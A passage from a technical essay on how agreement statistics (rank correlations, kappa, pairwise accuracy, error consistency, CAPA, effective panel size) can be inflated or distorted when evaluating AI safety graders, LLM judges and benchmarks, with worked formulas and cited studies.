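With 80% refusals, ρ falls from 0.98 at s = 0 to 0.87 at s = 0.1 and 0.44 at s = 0.5. As the share of refusals nears 100%, ρ approaches 1 − s. For graders who toss a coin between zero and a higher score, the limit is 0.5, the same as for kappa when all the easy cases are safe. The near-perfect correlations in the table depend on both graders reliably separating contested responses from refusals. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) covers a related case, in which the rest of the distribution also produces zeros and adds to the ties.

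Graders may also differ in how often they give a 0. Suppose a human gives 0 to 80% of responses and a classifier gives 0 to only 50%, all of which the human also scored 0. Even if the two never rank two responses in opposite orders, ρ can't exceed 0.75, which follows from bounds that Arends and colleagues derive. A ρ of 0.7 would then be close to the maximum, although it would look mediocre beside the 0.98 of two graders who agree only about refusals.

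### Noise near the floor and Pearson's correlation

Classifiers often output probabilities, so a refusal may get 0.003 or 0.008 instead of exactly 0. If both graders' scores for refusals contain this kind of random noise, the ties disappear and the refusals spread over the bottom of each ordering. The covariance stays the same but the variance grows, and the formula becomes

ρ = 3w(1 − w) + r(1 − w)³

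At w = 0.8 with r = 0, ρ is now 0.48 instead of 0.98. Perfect agreement on the contested responses would raise it only to 0.49. If one grader gives exact zeros and the other gives noisy scores near zero, ρ is 0.69. Rounding both sets of scores to one decimal place would restore the ties and bring ρ back to 0.98, as long as no contested response rounds to 0. A team could therefore double its reported correlation by rounding its scores, without changing its grader.

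Something similar can happen at the top of the scale. According to *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), language-model judges' scores concentrate near the top of a 1–10 scale and often tie. When the judges scored the same response ten times, even the most stable judges gave their most common score only 70–80% of the time. Because the scores are so close together, a one-point change can move a response past many others in the ranking.

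Noise spread over the whole scale lowers ρ. Suppose two graders have ρ = 0.8 on sound items, but a quarter of the items have scoring rules so vague that the graders' scores are unrelated. The overall ρ is then 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, assuming scores on the vague items are distributed like those on the other items. Vague items can therefore offset the increase in ρ from shared zeros, and a benchmark with many of both may still have an ordinary-looking correlation.

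Pearson's r uses the scores themselves, so small differences among refusals hardly affect it. It depends instead on how far the contested scores are above 0 compared with their spread. If both graders' contested scores have mean m and variance v, and a Pearson correlation of q, then for all responses

Pearson's r = (wm² + qv) / (wm² + v)

Contested scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1/12. With 80% refusals and q = 0, Pearson's r is then 0.71, and adding more refusals can't raise it above 0.75. If the contested scores instead cluster around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, Pearson's r is 0.98. Spearman's ρ is 0.98 in both cases because it ignores the distance between scores. Pearson's r treats a score of 0.02 as almost the same as a refusal, but in the ranking that response is above the refusals by at least 40% of the list's length.

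### How to count tied pairs

Machine translation evaluation faces the same problem, because good systems now produce many error-free translations. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) examined expert scores for three language pairs. Experts gave equal scores to 42% to 53% of the pairs of translations of the same source text, and most of these ties were between two error-free translations. Automated metrics varied much more. On English–German, one that predicts a continuous score tied 0.7% of translation pairs, while one that prompts GPT-4 for a score tied 69.6%.

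The choice of statistic determines what these ties do to the result. Unlike τ-b, τ-a (the simple version of Kendall's τ) keeps tied pairs in its denominator. Deutsch and colleagues propose pairwise accuracy with credit for ties, which is the share of all pairs that the metric either orders correctly or correctly leaves tied. For refusals that both graders score 0, the formulas are

τ-a = (1 − w)[2w + t(1 − w)]

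pairwise accuracy = 1 − (1 − w)²(1 − t)/2

| Share of refusals (w) | τ-a if t = 0 | Highest possible τ-a | τ-b if t = 0 | Pairwise accuracy if t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 87.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 98% |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 99.5% |

τ-a falls once more than half of the responses are refusals, which might seem to solve the problem. But its maximum falls too, and at w = 0.8 graders who order the contested responses at random get 0.32 out of a possible 0.36. Pairwise accuracy rises fastest, because every pair of refusals counts as a success.

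Deutsch and colleagues have a good reason for giving metrics credit for correctly predicted ties: without it, a metric that makes more mistakes can score as well or better. In their example, the human scores for six items are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. The first metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. The second gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gets six pairs wrong because it ranks the four tied items. τ-b is almost the same for both, at 0.78 and 0.77, and τ-a is higher for the second, at 0.60 compared with 0.47. Pairwise accuracy, which counts correctly predicted ties, is 93% for the first metric and 60% for the second.

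If these were harmfulness scores, however, the metric with 93% accuracy would have put the only two harmful responses in the wrong order. The other metric would have ordered them correctly and made all its mistakes among refusals. Pairwise accuracy suits translation researchers who want a metric to recognise equally good translations, but it is a poor way to check whether a safety grader can rank contested responses.

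They also suggest splitting pairwise accuracy into separate figures for tied and ordered pairs, including the share of the metric's orderings that are correct. This split doesn't isolate the contested responses either. With 80% refusals and t = 0, 94% of a grader's orderings are correct, because most of them put a contested response above a refusal. The figure would fall to 50% only if the count were restricted to pairs of contested responses.

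### Pooling criteria, questions and benchmarks

Pooling prompt categories with different average scores raises correlations, as it raises kappa. Suppose both graders' scores average 0.2 in one category and 0.8 in another of equal size, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and no correlation within either category. When the two categories are pooled, Pearson's r is 0.9 and Spearman's ρ is about 0.75.

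In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) report on five experts who rated 30 answers from ChatInvent, AstraZeneca's drug-discovery assistant, on four criteria. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.63 for completeness and between 0.12 and 0.27 for relevancy, structural clarity and scope adherence, so the average was about 0.3. When Granqvist and colleagues pooled all the ratings, kappa was 0.54. They explain that differences between the criteria contribute to the pooled figure and recommend interpreting the agreement between judges and humans separately for each criterion.

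Scope adherence, meaning whether the assistant stays within its intended role, is the criterion closest to safety and had the lowest agreement. Individual experts marked from 1 to 13 of the 30 answers as below target, so they apparently understood the criterion very differently. An evaluator who saw only the pooled 0.54 would have no reason to suspect this.

Adding scores together also hides questions where agreement is weak. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had language models grade a computer-vision exam taken by 570 students and a machine-learning exam taken by 1,038. They compared each model's marks with the average of two human graders' marks, for each question and for the total. In all 74 runs where every correlation was defined, ρ was higher for the total than for the weakest question. The median gap was 0.20 on the computer-vision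 exam and 0.12 on the machine-learning exam. In one run, a small Gemini model prompted to grade harshly had a ρ of 0.78, 0.59 and 0.81 on the three computer-vision questions but 0.83 on the total.

The total's correlation would exceed the weakest question's fairly often even without any special effect, so the consistency of the result is less striking than it sounds. But in the harsh run it also exceeded the best question's, probably because strong students tend to do well on every question, while a grader's errors on different questions partly cancel. The 0.83 fairly describes how well the model ranks students, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the model can mark the second question. A safety score that sums several criteria could hide a weak criterion in the same way.

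Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found large differences between benchmarks that a single overall agreement figure does not show. Six language models and twelve graduate students scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. The study measures agreement with the intraclass correlation, which compares the variation between items with the disagreement among graders, so it is higher when items differ more.

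| Benchmark, scored 0–5 | Reliability of the model panel | Agreement between model and human averages |
|---|---|---|
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 0.969 | 0.905 |
| ToxiGen (toxic statements) | 0.963 | 0.862 |
| MoralChoice (moral choices) | 0.957 | 0.891 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 0.820 | 0.565 |
| MT-Bench (open-ended answers) | 0.632 | 0.517 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.573 | 0.582 |
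| All six pooled | 0.944 | 0.853 |

The pooled reliability is 0.944, well above the 0.82 average of the six separate figures. Li and colleagues call this a "reliability illusion" and attribute it to the benchmarks with clear-cut answers, which account for most of the pooled variation. The panel figures also appear to describe the average of six models, which is more reliable than any one of them. If so, the standard conversion puts the reliability of a single model at about 0.74 for the pooled items and 0.18 for SummEval. The SummEval figure is more relevant to a developer who uses one judge to score open-ended text.

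Low agreement statistics on the open-ended benchmarks don't necessarily mean large errors, though. The models' average score differed from the humans' by 8.5% of the scale on MT-Bench and 13% on ToxiGen, yet the intraclass correlation was much lower on MT-Bench, probably because the answers there differed less in quality. An evaluator therefore needs the average error as well.

### When the correlation is undefined

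A correlation is undefined when a grader gives every response the same score. This happened in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a trial of a chatbot that helps patients prepare for medical appointments. Clinicians rated conversations from 1 to 5, and their ratings were correlated with patients' survey answers. The researchers couldn't calculate a correlation for the medical safety of the chatbot's summaries because every session was rated 5.

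Almost all the other correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3. Tan and colleagues conclude that clinicians and patients judge different aspects of the chatbot. That may be right, but high ratings could explain part of the result for safety, where more than 90% of sessions got a 4 or 5 on every applicable step. If clinicians gave 95% of sessions the same rating and the patients' answers had no ties, ρ couldn't exceed about 0.38. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) acknowledges the same problem in its comparison of a language-model judge with 16 human experts. Where both gave scores near the maximum, there was little variation to rank.

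A broken grader can also produce an undefined correlation. When Habibullah and colleagues added harsh instructions, including one never to give partial credit for code that doesn't run correctly, three open models gave nearly every student a zero on the computer-vision exam. One gave all students the same total, so its correlation with the human graders was undefined. Another gave totals with a standard deviation of 0.09 points out of 35, and its correlation was −0.01. The two models failed in practically the same way, but only the second would lower an average correlation that leaves out undefined values. Reporting how often each score was given, as Rao and Callison-Burch recommend, would distinguish a useless grader from a set of summaries that really are all safe.

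Undefined correlations become common when evaluators avoid pooling different prompts, for example by calculating a correlation among the responses to each prompt and then averaging over prompts. Deutsch and colleagues describe the equivalent practice in translation, where each group contains only about 15 systems and researchers drop the groups with undefined correlations. They showed that dropping these groups can inflate a metric's average correlation. When they rounded one metric's scores into a few broad bands, more of the difficult groups had constant scores and dropped out, and the average τ-b over the remaining groups rose by a large margin.

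A safety grader that gives 0 to every response on the prompts it finds hard would benefit in the same way. Counting undefined correlations as 0 would remove this benefit, but it would also penalise a grader for correctly giving equal scores to a set of refusals. Pairwise accuracy with credit for ties is always defined, so no prompt drops out, but a prompt that every model refuses adds a perfect score to the average.

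## Agreement between rankings of models

A prompt that every model refuses raises agreement between graders, but it can't change a ranking of the models, because it adds the same amount to every model's score. Suppose three models all pass 80 of 100 items, and on the other 20, model A passes 15, B passes 10 and C passes 5. The models rank A, B, C whether or not the 80 items are counted.

| Model | Score on the 20 items | Score on all 100 |
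|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 95% |
| B | 50% | 90% |
| C | 25% | 85% |

Each score on the full benchmark is 80 points plus a fifth of the score on the 20 items. Adding a constant or rescaling the scores doesn't affect Pearson's correlation, so the correlation with another benchmark stays the same, as do ρ and τ. But rounding is more likely to produce ties when scores are 5 points apart instead of 25.

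On a saturated benchmark, where nearly every model passes most items, chance can easily reorder the top models. On 300 items, a model that fails 1% of the time fails about three, and one that fails 2% of the time fails about six. If the failures are independent, the second model ties or beats the first in roughly one run in five. The real figure may be higher, since Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated runs often vary more than this kind of calculation predicts, especially for AI agents.

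Near-constant items therefore tend to lower the agreement between two rankings. Agreement rises when the rankings include easy comparisons, meaning pairs of models so far apart that almost any benchmark would put them in the same order.

### Tiers of models

Suppose the models fall into T equally large tiers, and two benchmarks both put every model in the right tier. Inside each tier, the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of r. With places again written as fractions of the list, their variance over the whole list is 1/12. Each tier covers 1/T of the list, so places inside it have a variance of 1/(12T²). The remaining variance, 1/12 − 1/(12T²), lies between tiers, where the benchmarks agree perfectly. The covariance is this between-tier part plus r times the within-tier part, and dividing it by 1/12 gives

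ρ = 1 − (1 − r)/T²

For Kendall's τ, about one pair of models in every T comes from a single tier. If the Kendall correlation inside each tier is t, then

τ = 1 − (1 − t)/T

| Number of tiers (T) | ρ if r = 0 | ρ if r = −1 | τ if t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

With three tiers, ρ is 0.89 even if the two benchmarks' rankings are uncorrelated within every tier, and 0.78 if they rank each tier in opposite orders. The formulas assume many models and no ties, but 12 models in three tiers give almost the same result (0.90 for r = 0). A correlation of 0.89 might be enough for a buyer to avoid the worst models, but it doesn't help a developer choose between two models in the top tier.

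A single weak model can have a similar effect. If one of ten models comes last on both benchmarks and the orders of the other nine are unrelated, ρ is 0.27 on average. Pearson's correlation can be much higher because it also depends on how far behind the weak model is. Suppose it scores D standard deviations below the average of the other models on both benchmarks, and the others' scores are uncorrelated. For n models in total,

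Pearson's r = D²/(D² + n)

With ten models, this is 0.71 for D = 5 and 0.91 for D = 10.

### Outlier systems in machine translation

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found this effect in the results of the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation, whose organisers compare automatic metrics with human ratings of whole translation systems. Across the 22 English–German systems, YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with the source text, had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the human ratings. Without two outlier systems, the correlation was −0.01. On English–Kazakh, removing two of the 11 systems lowered the correlation for BLEU, the standard metric based on matching word sequences, from 0.85 to 0.58.

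To identify outliers, they subtract the median human score from each system's human score and divide by 1.483 times the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median). They drop a system if the result is above 2.5 or below −2.5. Medians are safer here than the mean and standard deviation, which outliers would distort. The rule uses only human scores, because a system with an ordinary human score and an unusual metric score is evidence of a fault in the metric.

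Removing outliers can also raise a correlation. On English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to a very poor system, and its correlation rose from −0.77 to 0.13 without that system. Reporting only the second figure would hide a serious mistake, so it is better to report both.

The conference organisers had already noticed that correlations often dropped when they kept only the best systems. Mathur and colleagues doubt that this shows metrics are especially weak at judging good translations. They calculated correlations for groups of four neighbouring systems throughout the ranking. On German–English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, although the two groups share three systems. We should expect erratic results from such small groups. For two unrelated rankings of n models, ρ has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1),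 which is 0.58 for four models and still 0.33 for ten.

Comparing systems in pairs avoids calculating correlations on tiny groups of systems. Mathur and colleagues compared 1,362 pairs from all the languages and found that a BLEU difference of one or two points, typical of published improvements, matched a real difference in human ratings only about half the time. Even when the scores were three to five points apart, about a quarter of the pairs contained systems of similar quality.

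Other translation researchers soon changed their tests. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) evaluates metrics on the top systems only, partly because people usually want to compare systems that are close in quality. *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2021) removes outliers instead. Language-model judges have a similar problem with close comparisons. Their agreement with humans fell towards 70% for models close in quality, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. Noise in the human labels may explain some of that fall, since *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out that such noise prevents any metric from scoring perfectly.

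### Benchmark agreement testing

Developers of a new benchmark often validate it by correlating its scores with those of an established one. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) call this benchmark agreement testing and examine it in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, using results for over 200 models. The benchmarks they name mostly test general ability rather than safety. They calculated Kendall's τ between each pair of seven benchmarks over 20 randomly chosen models. The values range from 0.36 to 0.87, with a median of 0.75. By the formula above, two benchmarks that sorted models into the same four tiers but had no agreement on the order within each tier would also give 0.75.

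Perlitz and colleagues tested the effect of easy comparisons by measuring agreement on groups of models drawn at random and on groups of models with neighbouring ranks. For groups of the same size, agreement was lower among neighbours, and the difference was larger for smaller groups. They add that the top three models are almost never the same across benchmarks. Agreement (τ) between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, where users vote on the answers of anonymous models, varied from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models they included.

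Low agreement on how to rank neighbouring models is hard to interpret, because the benchmarks may measure different things or their scores may be too noisy to separate similar models. Perlitz and colleagues did not measure this noise and left it for future work. High agreement on neighbouring models is more informative, since noisy benchmarks would rarely produce it.

They recommend using at least ten models, sampled at random from the full range of quality, and averaging several established benchmarks into one reference. These changes, together with a new way of judging the result, cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. But a stable correlation may still be inflated, because sampling from the full range includes many easy comparisons. Their advice to report agreement separately for groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models seems more important for anyone choosing among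 the best models.

Perlitz and colleagues replace fixed thresholds for agreement, which vary between papers. One paper requires 0.8 for both rank and score correlations, and another requires 0.7 for rank correlations. They found that Pearson's correlation is roughly 0.86τ + 0.21, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, so a τ of 0.69 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.80, and a single threshold for both makes little sense. Their method compares a new benchmark's correlation with a reference to other benchmarks' correlations with the same reference. The new benchmark counts as agreeing if its correlation is no more than one standard deviation below their average. This partly corrects for easy comparisons, which raise all the correlations together if the models are the same. But the test is lenient, because about 84% of benchmarks pass if the correlations follow a normal distribution.

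### Rankings that share items

Evaluators who shorten a benchmark usually check the short version against the full one. The two share items, so they correlate even if the models don't really differ. Suppose all the models are equally safe and pass or fail each item independently, with variance σ². The number of passes has a variance of nσ² on the n chosen items and Nσ² on all N items. The covariance comes only from the shared items and is nσ². The correlation between the two scores over many models is therefore

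nσ² / √(nσ² × Nσ²) = √(n/N)

The correlation between the short and full versions is 0.5 when the short version has 100 of the 400 items, and 0.71 when it has 200. The full ranking in this example is due entirely to random variation, and the short version contains part of that same variation because they share items.

Only items whose outcomes vary between models count towards n and N. Suppose 300 of the 400 items have the same outcome for every model. A random subset of 100 items would include about 25 of the 100 that vary, so the correlation would still be about 0.5. A subset of 100 that included 81 of the varying items would reach 0.9. A selection method that favours informative items, for example by using item response theory, can therefore produce a high correlation with the full benchmark even if all the differences between models are due to chance.

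Real differences between models reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose the models' true pass rates average 90%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and all items are equally difficult. Scores on a random 100 items would have a correlation of 0.69 with scores on the full 400, 0.42 with scores on the other 300, and 0.55 with the true pass rates. The first correlation is higher than the third because of the shared items, and the second is lower than the third because scores on the other 300 items are also noisy. Reporting the first two together would be useful.

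Perlitz and colleagues note that several papers on shorter benchmarks calculated their correlations over all available models. Easy comparisons and shared items could both raise such a correlation.

### Judges and humans scoring the same models

Evaluators also validate a language-model judge by checking whether it ranks models as humans do. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) collected 2,500 responses from 25 models to 20 everyday prompts. Three language models rated all the responses on five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The trait closest to safety is guardedness, which covers caution and refusal.

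| Correlation between judges and humans | Deference (lowest) | Guardedness (highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Over the 300 responses | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Over the 25 models, same responses | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Over the 25 models, judges using all 2,500 responses | 0.25 | 0.63 |

Agreement is higher for model averages than for individual responses because averaging cancels many of the errors on individual responses, as it did with the exam totals of Habibullah and colleagues. The human average for each model comes from a median of 37 ratings. The higher agreement does not mean that the judges are better at identifying a single overcautious response.

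Contreras warns that the results for the 300 responses benefit from a "deliberately widened score range", because the responses were sampled from the low, middle and high thirds of the judges' scores. The correlation for guardedness falls from 0.78 to 0.63 when the judges' averages use all 2,500 responses, but the wider range may not be the only reason. In the smaller set, humans and judges rated the same dozen or so responses per model. If a model's responses in that set happened to be unusually cautious, both would rate the model as cautious, which would raise the correlation just as shared items do.

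Takami, Tateisi and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of models can matter. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions*, they gave 11 models questions from Japan's national school assessment. Two of the researchers and GPT-4o marked the open-ended answers. The study reports the correlation between human and GPT-4o marks with and without two small open-weight models (models whose parameters are public).

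| Subject | Open-ended questions | All 11 models | Without the two open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 10 | 0.899 | 0.934 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 0.600 | 0.582 |
| Japanese | 4 | about 0 | −0.598 |

In science, the correlation rises slightly without the two models. They were among the weakest, but human graders gave GPT-4o-mini the same score of 30%, so removing them didn't narrow the range. The correlation recalculated from the published scores without all three is still 0.90, so easy comparisons with weak models don't explain the agreement. However, GPT-4o's marks were on average ten percentage points lower than the humans', a difference that a correlation doesn't measure.

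The change in Japanese comes from one model, Gemma 3 12B, which scored 0% with both the humans and GPT-4o. Removing it takes the correlation from 0 to −0.50. Takami and colleagues recommend caution with the Japanese results because there were only four questions and the human scores varied little. The −0.598 also depends on one rater's judgments of two answers. Seven of the nine remaining models got 25% from the humans, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 37.5% because that rater accepted one more answer from each than the other rater did. If that rater had rejected those two answers, all nine models would have had the same human score and the correlation would be undefined.

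## Agreement between the answers of different models

Two models with the same benchmark score may fail the same items or entirely different ones, and a ranking can't show which. The overlap matters when one model checks another's work, because the checker will miss the mistakes it shares with the other model. It also matters when several models vote on a verdict, because votes based on the same mistake are not independent evidence. Evaluators can measure the overlap in passes and failures with the statistics they use for agreement between graders.

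### Agreement expected from accuracy

If two models pass shares a₁ and a₂ of the items and their failures are unrelated, the share of items on which they agree is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

If two models fail items independently and each passes half of them, they agree on 50% of the items. If each passes 95%, they agree on 0.9025 + 0.0025, or 90.5%, and if each passes 99%, they agree on about 98%. On a safety benchmark that nearly every model passes, high agreement between two models is therefore almost no evidence of whether they have the same weaknesses.

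Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a correction called error consistency, which is Cohen's kappa computed on right and wrong outcomes, with the formula above as the chance agreement. They used it to compare image-recognition networks with human observers. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ was 0.33 between humans and 0.07 between humans and a standard network, ResNet-50. It was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the networks probably use strategies that are similar to one another's and different from people's.

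Their model of chance gives each observer the same probability of success on every image. Real items differ in difficulty, and this alone makes error consistency positive. Suppose two models both pass half of the items every time, and on the other half each passes or fails as if by tossing its own coin. Each has an accuracy of 75%, so the expected agreement is 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625. The observed agreement is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and

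κ = (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.33

As with the two graders and the refusals, κ results entirely from the difference between easy and hard items. More generally, if two models err independently on each item, observed agreement exceeds expected agreement by twice the covariance, across items, between their chances of passing. Error consistency is therefore positive whenever items that are harder for one model tend to be harder for the other.

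Geirhos and colleagues accept part of this, since they treat finding the same images easy or hard as a sign of a similar strategy. A low κ is also easier to interpret than a high one. Shared difficulty raises κ, so the near-zero κ between people and ResNet-50 is good evidence that they fail for different reasons, whereas the κ of 0.71 between two networks could have several explanations.

As in the news study, κ can depend on a few cases. If two models each fail nine of 300 safety prompts, κ is −0.03 when they share no failures and 0.20 when they share two. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recalculated earlier comparisons of networks with people and found that the confidence intervals for individual networks overlapped, so it was unclear which network was most like a human.

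### An early comparison of kappa and difficulty

In 2002, Pedersen's *Assessing System Agreement and Instance Difficulty in the Lexical Sample Tasks* examined both kappa and item difficulty in SENSEVAL-2, a competition in which programs had to identify the intended sense of an ambiguous word. Pedersen calculated kappa for pairs of systems based on whether each answer was right or wrong, and measured the difficulty of each of the 4,328 English test cases by how many of 23 systems got it right. There were 262 cases that no system got right, and only 28 that all 23 got right.

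Pedersen had earlier proposed that about half of such cases are easy for most systems, a quarter are possible for some, and a quarter are too hard for any. He suggested that this amounts to a kappa of around 0.5 between two systems. But if two systems both pass the easy half, both fail the hardest quarter, and each have an independent 50% chance of passing each remaining case, kappa is 0.73. A kappa of 0.5 would then be lower than difficulty alone produces. The real cases don't divide so neatly, and the published counts imply an average kappa of only about 0.3 over all pairs, including weak baselines. Still, a kappa that suggests moderate similarity may result from difficulty alone.

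The pairs with the highest and lowest agreement are more informative. One system's outcomes on verbs had a κ of 0.88 with those of a baseline that always chose a word's most common sense. Pedersen suspected that the system usually defaulted to that sense. Some pairs of strong systems had a κ near 0.1 on the same test, so difficulty common to all the systems can't explain the 0.88.

The correct senses of the 262 unsolved cases had an average of eight training examples, compared with 47 for the cases that every system solved. The unsolved cases may have been hard partly because the systems learned from the same few examples, so difficulty and shared error are less clearly separate.

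### Two attempts to correct for accuracy

Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they are different answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, addressed this with a measure named CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). For multiple-choice questions, it has the same form as kappa:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

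The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own stated probabilities. For each question, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for every option and adds the products, then averages over questions. The expected agreement is

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × (average of 1/(n − 1))

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and n is the number of options. The last factor assumes that wrong answers fall evenly on the wrong options. For two models at 80% on four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.653, compared with 0.68 for error consistency.

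CAPA adjusts for accuracy but not for difficulty. Suppose again that two models know the answers to the same half of the questions and guess at random on the rest. With four options, their accuracy is 62.5% and c_obs is also 0.625. Expected agreement is 0.391 + 0.141/3 = 0.4375, so CAPA is 0.1875/0.5625 = 0.33, the same as in the coin-tossing example. If the share of known questions is w, CAPA is w/(1 + w) for any number of options.

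Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge free-text answers by 39 models to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of hard academic questions. The judges had no reference answers, and they gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between marks and similarity was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge, after controlling for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. Shared difficulty affects this result less than it affects CAPA's absolute level, because each judge is compared with many models on the same questions.

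Their other main result is that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured similarity within each group between models from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. To test whether difficulty explained this, they sorted questions by the share of models that answered correctly. Similarity was roughly constant across difficulty levels, rising slightly on the hardest questions. This is evidence against a simple difficulty effect, but the check averages over all five accuracy groups, so it does not show whether similarity would still rise with accuracy among questions of equal difficulty.

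In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. They used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, when both err | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
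| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Counting only the questions that both models get wrong removes the agreement that comes from both being right, and with it most of the easy questions. Models can still agree because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If a question has three wrong options, and one attracts about three quarters of all mistakes while the other two split the rest, two models that err independently will choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both are wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct and some questions are harder, and they leave a measure that accounts for this to future work.

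Comparisons between pairs of models give better evidence of shared error than the average agreement rate does. Two HELM models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Tempting wrong options alone can't explain this, because the average pair on that leaderboard gave the same answer on only 60% of the questions that both got wrong. In a regression, models from the same company also agreed more on their errors, by 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2 on HELM. More accurate models agreed more too, even after accounting for company, but this result is more ambiguous because accurate models fail mainly on harder questions, which may have more tempting wrong options.

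### Panels of judges and safety items

Correlated errors reduce the value of a panel. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the variance of their average error is the same as for

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, and the published totals imply that on 29 of those they all gave the same wrong label.

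Kohli tested whether item difficulty explained the correlation between judges' errors by sorting the items into three bands according to how much people disagreed on them, then shuffling each judge's errors within each band. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty measured this way accounts for little of the original correlation. The test may understate the effect of difficulty, because three bands are coarse and an item that is easy for people can be hard for language models.

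In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), judges chose the better of two responses on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety training.

| Judges | RewardBench 2: accuracy | Error correlation | PKU-SafeRLHF: accuracy | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.29 |
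| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 65% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 71% | 0.60 |

On the safety pairs, the three judges from different companies provide about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average judge.

Mistakes in the reference labels could produce much of the correlation among accurate judges. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong, and two judges make independent mistakes on 3% of pairs. Both will usually be marked wrong on the mislabelled pairs. Their measured accuracy is then 92% and their error correlation is 0.59, close to the RewardBench 2 figures for the last group in the table. For judges that are really wrong on 32% of pairs, the same bad labels would produce a correlation of only 0.03. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of labels at random and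 found little change, but they did this for the weaker open-weight judges, for which one would expect little change. Label errors could also contribute to the findings that more capable models share more errors.

However, bad labels are not always the main cause of correlated errors between models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found such errors in models' rough numerical estimates for the same items. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those answers changed the average error per item by only about 5%.

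### Conditioning on difficulty

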